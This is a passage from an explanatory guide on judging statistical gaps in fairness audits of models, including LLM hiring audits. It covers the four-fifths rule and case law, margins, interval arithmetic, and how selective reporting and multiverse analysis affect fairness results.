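| 5 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Of the nine models that pass with a 1-point margin, five have a significant gap. Models with nearly equal gaps can differ in significance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of 0.37 points was significant, while Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 0.35 was not. A non-significant gap also doesn't show that a model is neutral. The interval for GPT-5.4-mini includes a gap of 0.48 points in favor of Black-associated names, which is larger than the significant gaps of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

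Grok's gap of 0.40 percentage points changes one applicant's chance of a callback by 1 in 250, compared with an overall callback rate of 58%. Someone with a white-associated name who sent 50 applications would get 0.2 fewer callbacks on average. The gap is a quarter of the 1.6 points by which human recruiters at large US companies favored white-associated names in the field experiment on which Gao and colleagues modeled their study.

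Across a million applications, however, the same gap amounts to 4,000 callbacks. A biased recruiter affects the people who apply to one employer, whereas a popular model could tilt decisions in the same direction at thousands of employers. Regulators have a reason to look at the total effect because no single applicant could detect it.

The total should be read as cautiously as a p-value, since any gap looks important when multiplied by a large enough number. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate. The 95% interval for Grok's gap runs from 0.07 to 0.75 points, or 700 to 7,500 callbacks per million applications, and the gap is no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. The estimate would apply to real hiring only if employers used a similar prompt and followed the model's answer. A gap of 0.4 points is a weak reason for one applicant to avoid an employer,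 but it could be a good reason for a company that screens millions of people to investigate.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Grok gave different answers to the two profiles in 1,667 pairs, about 7% of the total. It favored the Black-associated name in 881 of them and the white-associated name in 786, so most of the differences canceled out. Some of these differences may be noise between calls, but the average gap doesn't measure how often a name affects an individual decision.

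### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance in US law

US employment law considers both the size of a gap and its statistical significance. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which Constangy's *The Big Ten* dates to 1978, include the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

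The rule measures a ratio, so the gap it allows depends on how many people an employer selects.

| Selection rates | Gap, points | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 65% | 15 | 0.81 | passes |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.75 | fails |
| 5 of 10 and 3 of 10 people | 20 | 0.60 | fails, because of two people |

Courts have often relied on statistical significance rather than the size of the gap. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court wrote that in large samples, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would cast doubt on chance as the cause. Later that year, it applied the same reasoning to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to a p-value of 0.05.

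The two standards can conflict. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed a drug test. The ratio of the pass rates was far above four-fifths, but the difference was statistically significant, and a federal appeals court declined to require practical significance as well. The hiring audit would produce the same conflict. Every model in it passes the four-fifths rule, but the largest gap, 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B (a callback ratio of about 0.93), is about 12 standard errors from zero.

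The rule's official status is changing because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued a final rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Readers who rely on the rule may want to check whether the rescission is complete.

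Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the law against employment discrimination or overturn court decisions. The EEOC says in its 2026 regulatory plan that Title VII, the main statute on employment discrimination, lets it issue legislative regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule was therefore guidance, not a statutory limit. The agency also says that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Passing the four-fifths rule never guaranteed protection from liability, and because the rule applies to selection rates, it does not set an acceptable gap in accuracy.

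### Who sets the margin

Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. Statistics cannot determine it, because it depends on the consequences. Three extra mistakes per 100 people may be tolerable in a film recommender but not in a cancer test. The margin may also need to differ by type of error.

Regulators can set a margin for everyone, as Colorado's draft insurance rule does with its 5% limit on price differences. Where regulators have not set one, developers often choose their own. Developers have a reason to prefer a wide margin, and the people their system serves badly, who would usually want a narrow one, are rarely consulted. Researchers sometimes take the margin from earlier findings, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

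Some researchers set the margin to the smallest gap their study could detect. For groups A and B, that would be about 10 points when calculated over people. A smaller test set would raise the margin, so a developer who collected less data would be allowed a larger gap.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results is just as unreliable. Over seeds, the gap between A and B passes with any margin above 4.3 points, so a team that had seen the interval could choose 4.5 and declare the gap negligible. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that they adopted the margin in their image-model example only at the analysis stage, so they treat the example as an illustration. A dated plan would let outsiders check when a team chose its margin. Publishing the 90% interval would also let readers apply their own margins. For example, a reader who tolerates gaps of up to 2 points would not accept that the gap between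 A and B is negligible.

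## Checking a published comparison and reporting your own

Suppose a paper reports two groups' accuracies as "90.0 ± 0.3 against 87.0 ± 1.6, five seeds" and mentions elsewhere that the test set has 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B. These figures are the invented data, rounded, and a reader can reconstruct most of the analysis from them.

### Recalculating from one line of a table

If the numbers after "±" are standard deviations, Welch's formula gives a standard error over seeds of √(0.3²/5 + 1.6²/5), or 0.73 points. The gap of 3.0 points is 4.1 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.013. The original ten scores gave a ratio of 4.16 and a p-value of 0.012, so rounding has little effect.

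The paired test requires the gap from each run, which the table omits, but the two scores' standard deviations put bounds on the result. The standard deviation of the gap is at least 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 points, if the scores are perfectly positively correlated across runs, and at most 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 points, if they are perfectly negatively correlated. The paired t is therefore between 3.5 and 5.2 and the p-value between 0.007 and 0.024, so the gap over seeds is significant at the 0.05 level whatever the correlation.

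The interval over people uses only the accuracies and the group sizes:

3.0 ± 1.96 × √(90 × 10/1,000 + 87 × 13/100) = 3.0 ± 6.8, or −3.8 to +9.8 points

If the paper omits the group sizes, the reader can still calculate the minimum size group B would need for the gap to be significant. At these accuracies, a 3-point gap can't be significant over people unless group B has at least 480 members, however large group A is.

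SciPy's `ttest_ind_from_stats` runs Welch's test on published means and standard deviations if `equal_var=False`. In the Python library statsmodels, `confint_proportions_2indep` calculates the confidence interval over people and can use Newcombe's method.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, rechecked a published ranking of nine language models using their accuracies and the number of test questions, 14,042. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, though each would have been significant without it. The models answered the same questions, so a paired test would probably have been more sensitive, but it requires each model's result on every question.

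Some papers instead compare the spread across groups with the noise between runs. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report a mistake they made with this comparison in an earlier draft. They divided the difference between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two runs, got about 2.4, and read it as a substantial disparity. But even when the groups don't differ, the average range of six normally distributed scores is 2.25 times the average difference between two. Dividing 2.4 by 2.25 gives 1.07, about what chance would produce. The corresponding factor is 1.5 for three groups and 2.7 for ten.

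### What the "±" stands for

Papers use "±" for standard deviations, standard errors and the half-widths of intervals, often without saying which. The choice can reverse the verdict on the printed example:

| Meaning of ± 0.3 and ± 1.6 | Standard error of the gap, points | Welch's t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over five seeds | 0.73 | 4.1 | 0.013 |
| Standard error over five seeds | 1.63 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
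| Half of a 95% interval, using 1.96 | 0.83 | 3.6 | 0.02 |
| Half of a 95% interval, using Student's t | 0.59 | 5.1 | 0.006 |

With five seeds, mistaking a standard deviation for a standard error makes t too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. With 25 seeds, the factor is 5.

If the caption and methods section don't make clear whether a ± value is a standard deviation or a standard error, other numbers in the paper may help. Suppose the paper reports ±1.6 points for group B's accuracy over five seeds, and a figure shows that accuracy ranging from 85% to 89%. The range of five values averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of 4 points fits a standard deviation of 1.6. If 1.6 were the standard error, the standard deviation would be 3.6 and the expected range would be about 8 points. Rows with different numbers of seeds can also help, because only standard errors shrink as seeds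 are added.

The group sizes can show whether the spread comes from seeds or from people. For these groups, the standard errors over people are 0.9 and 3.4 points, so a table with "± 0.9" and "± 3.4" would probably describe sampling variance. Values of 0.4 and 1.5 would suggest that the analyst wrongly treated all 5,500 decisions from the five runs as independent.

### Two intervals can overlap although the groups differ

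Suppose group B also had 1,000 people, with the same accuracies as before.

| | Estimate | 95% interval over people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group A | 90.0% | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| Accuracy, group B | 87.0% | 84.9% to 89.1% |
| Gap | 3.0 points | 0.2 to 5.8 points |

The first two intervals overlap by a full point, yet the gap is significant (p = 0.035), so the interval to check is the one for the gap. Any gap above 2.8 points is significant, but the two intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 points, the sum of their half-widths. If the two standard errors are equal, requiring separate intervals is equivalent to using a p-value cut-off of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

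If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant, provided that the analyst used the right unit of replication. Many figures instead show one standard error on each side, and a gap between those bars may not indicate a significant difference. If the printed example contains standard errors, its bars run from 89.7 to 90.3 and from 85.4 to 88.6. They are more than a point apart, but the p-value is 0.13.

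### Choosing the result afterwards

A recalculation can't reveal which results the authors left out. From the same five invented runs, a developer could publish seed 4, where group A leads group C by 0.2 points, and a critic could publish seed 5, where the lead is 5.6 points. If a team always ran five seeds and published the one with the smallest gap, its reported gap between A and B would average about 1.4 points instead of 3.0.

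Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) showed in *D-Hacking* how this can make the worst method look best. They trained four kinds of model on mortgage applications from Boston, using software meant to equalize the selection rates of men and women, and repeated the procedure with ten random splits of the data.

| Model | Average gap over ten splits, points | Gap on one chosen split, points |
|---|---|---|
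| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other models, but on its best split it had the smallest gap of the four. A second demonstration, on German credit records, is less convincing because all four models had average gaps between 8.1 and 9.2 points.

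**Threshold.** A gap in selection rates also depends on how many people the model selects. Zhang and Chu adjusted their compressed language model's threshold so that it selected as many people as the original model. Its gap on the employment task then rose from 4.2 to 5.4 points, which exceeded the 5-point tolerance. After this change, the difference between the compressed and original models' gaps was small enough to be due to chance.

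An auditor can change a language model's bias score by choosing how the prompt is worded. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), five wordings with the same meaning moved each model's score by 5 to 14 points, although the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) argues that generative AI is especially open to such manipulation because researchers often test it in settings much simpler than real use.

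Wang describes a service where two groups have similar median waiting times, but a fault makes a few people in one group wait for hours. The problem shows up in the mean but not in the median. Wang advises against dropping outliers automatically, since they may be the people the system treats worst. Statistical controls can also change the result. In another of Wang's examples, a model's answers to one group are 1.5 points harsher on a ten-point scale, but only 0.6 points harsher after adjusting for question difficulty. Wang recommends publishing both figures and explaining what each one means.

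### Fairness hacking

P-hacking means trying many analyses until one is significant. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes a version that can aim for either result, since a company may want a non-significant gap and a critic a significant one. Either can search for the result they want by testing different attributes with one metric or different metrics on one attribute.

Meding and Hagendorff demonstrated both with a US survey of medical spending. They trained a logistic regression to predict how much health care people would use, and 134 of its inputs were yes-or-no attributes that could define two groups. For race, they calculated ordinary 95% intervals and intervals with a Bonferroni correction for all 134 attributes:

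| Metric | Gap, points | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to +9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to +0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant without the correction for multiple tests, but only the gap in selection rates remains significant with it. The correction protects against someone who searches 134 attributes for a gap and publishes the largest. But a company could hide a racial gap by testing 133 irrelevant attributes alongside race and correcting for all of them. An auditor who had planned to test only race would have found all three gaps significant. The number of tests in the correction therefore has to match a plan made before anyone sees the results.

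Switching metrics can reverse the direction of the apparent bias. Of 12 metrics for race, 8 indicated bias against Black people and 4 indicated bias against white people. These counts use only the sign of each estimate, so some of the disagreement may be noise. A multiple-testing correction does not solve this problem, because metrics can give conflicting results even when the difference between groups is real. Meding and Hagendorff recommend justifying the metric and registering the plan before the analysis.

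### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis runs every plausible combination of analytical choices and publishes all the results. Psychologists introduced it after many of their findings failed to replicate. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it for fairness. The paper's models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. Nine design choices, including the type of model, the threshold and whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, gave 61,440 combinations.

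The fairness score was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, the largest gap in true positive rate and the largest gap in false positive rate. A score of 0 means the groups had equal rates, and 1 is the largest possible gap. The models' scores ranged from 0 to 1.

Next, they kept each model fixed and varied its evaluation. They compared either all racial groups separately or white people with everyone else, kept or excluded certain small groups, and used the full test set or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. Together these choices give 28 ways to evaluate a model. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

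Very small groups probably explain much of this range. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and a true positive rate based on one person is always 0 or 1. The 94.51% figure therefore shows how much room there is to choose a flattering evaluation, but it is weak evidence of how unequally the models treat people. Some of the 28 evaluations are also harder to defend than others, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding groups.

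The researchers repeated the analysis of design choices with five other seeds and got very similar results. A random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most influential choices, so a team with little computing power can still use the method.

In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) extended the method rather than replicating the study. They compared 900 ways of predicting long-term unemployment from German records and found that design choices can affect how uncertain the predictions are for different groups. Their results do not confirm the 94.51%, because they used different outcome measures and two of the three authors worked on the original study. They also say that machine-learning researchers have been slow to adopt multiverse analysis.

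Someone still has to decide which choices are plausible. In a 2025 follow-up listed by MCML, a research center in Munich, researchers used input from members of the public to narrow the options. AI may reduce the work the method requires. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) proposes having many AI analysts work on the same data and publishing the full range of results and the exact prompts.

### Warning signs in a paper

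| Visible sign | Likely error |
|---|---|
| "±" without a definition | readers may take a standard deviation for a standard error, or the reverse |
| No group sizes, or only the total | the gap may depend on a handful of people |
| A sample size equal to people × runs | pseudoreplication |
| A tiny p-value from many splits of one data set | no correction for overlapping splits |
| An average of largest or absolute gaps, tested against zero | chance alone makes the average positive |
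| A two-sided Wilcoxon p-value below 0.0625 from five runs | a normal approximation instead of the exact test |
| "Significant for B but not for C, so B is worse off" | no direct comparison of B and C |
| "No significant gap, so the model is fair" | no margin, and perhaps too little data |
| One seed, or groups that change from table to table | selection after seeing the results |

These signs justify a recalculation or a question to the authors. They do not prove that the conclusion is wrong.

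### A specimen results paragraph

Krishnamachari contrasts a one-line claim, that one scheduling method reduces average delay by 60%, with a version that gives the number of seeds, the conditions tested, the test used and the conditions under which the advantage shrinks. He recommends choosing one primary metric beforehand and reporting the secondary metrics even when they are unflattering. For the invented data, assuming that the team planned its comparisons and margin in advance, a paragraph of this kind could read:

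> Five models, trained with seeds 1 to 5, classified the same 1,000 people in group A, 100 in group B and 50 in group C. The analysis plan, dated before training, specified three comparisons on one metric (accuracy) and a margin of 5 percentage points. Average accuracy was 90.0% for A, 87.0% for B and 88.0% for C. The gap between A and B was 3.0 points (by seed: 3.0, 2.4, 4.8, 1.2 and 3.6). Treating the run as the unit of replication gave a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.7 points (paired t-test, p = 0.022 after Holm's correction for three tests) and a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which lay within the margin. Treating the person as the unit gave a 95% interval of −2.6 to +11.2 points (Newcombe's method, for the seed 1 model, whose accuracies equal the averages). The training method therefore produces a gap smaller than the margin on this test set, but the data do not show whether a gap exists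 among other people, or whether it would be negligible. The other gaps were 2.0 points for A − C (corrected p = 0.22) and 1.0 point for C − B (corrected p = 0.30).

If the team had trained eight models and reported five, it would also need to say so in the paragraph and explain why. If it had picked group B after seeing the results, it would need to call the comparison exploratory. Zhang and Chu label each of their analyses as planned before any run, planned before a later stage, or added afterwards. They also propose that the auditor, not the company under audit, declare the groups, tests and computing configurations before scoring begins.

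Readers could rerun all of these tests from a table showing whether each model was right about each person, if privacy rules allow the team to publish one. Chandrahas's free Python library, evalci, takes a similar table and calculates intervals, paired tests, multiple-testing corrections and the sample size needed for a given power. It can also resample whole clusters, such as all the answers to one question. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) cites Multiversum, a Python package that helps with multiverse analyses. Krishnamachari has released an add-on for the coding assistant Claude Code that checks a draft paper against his advice.
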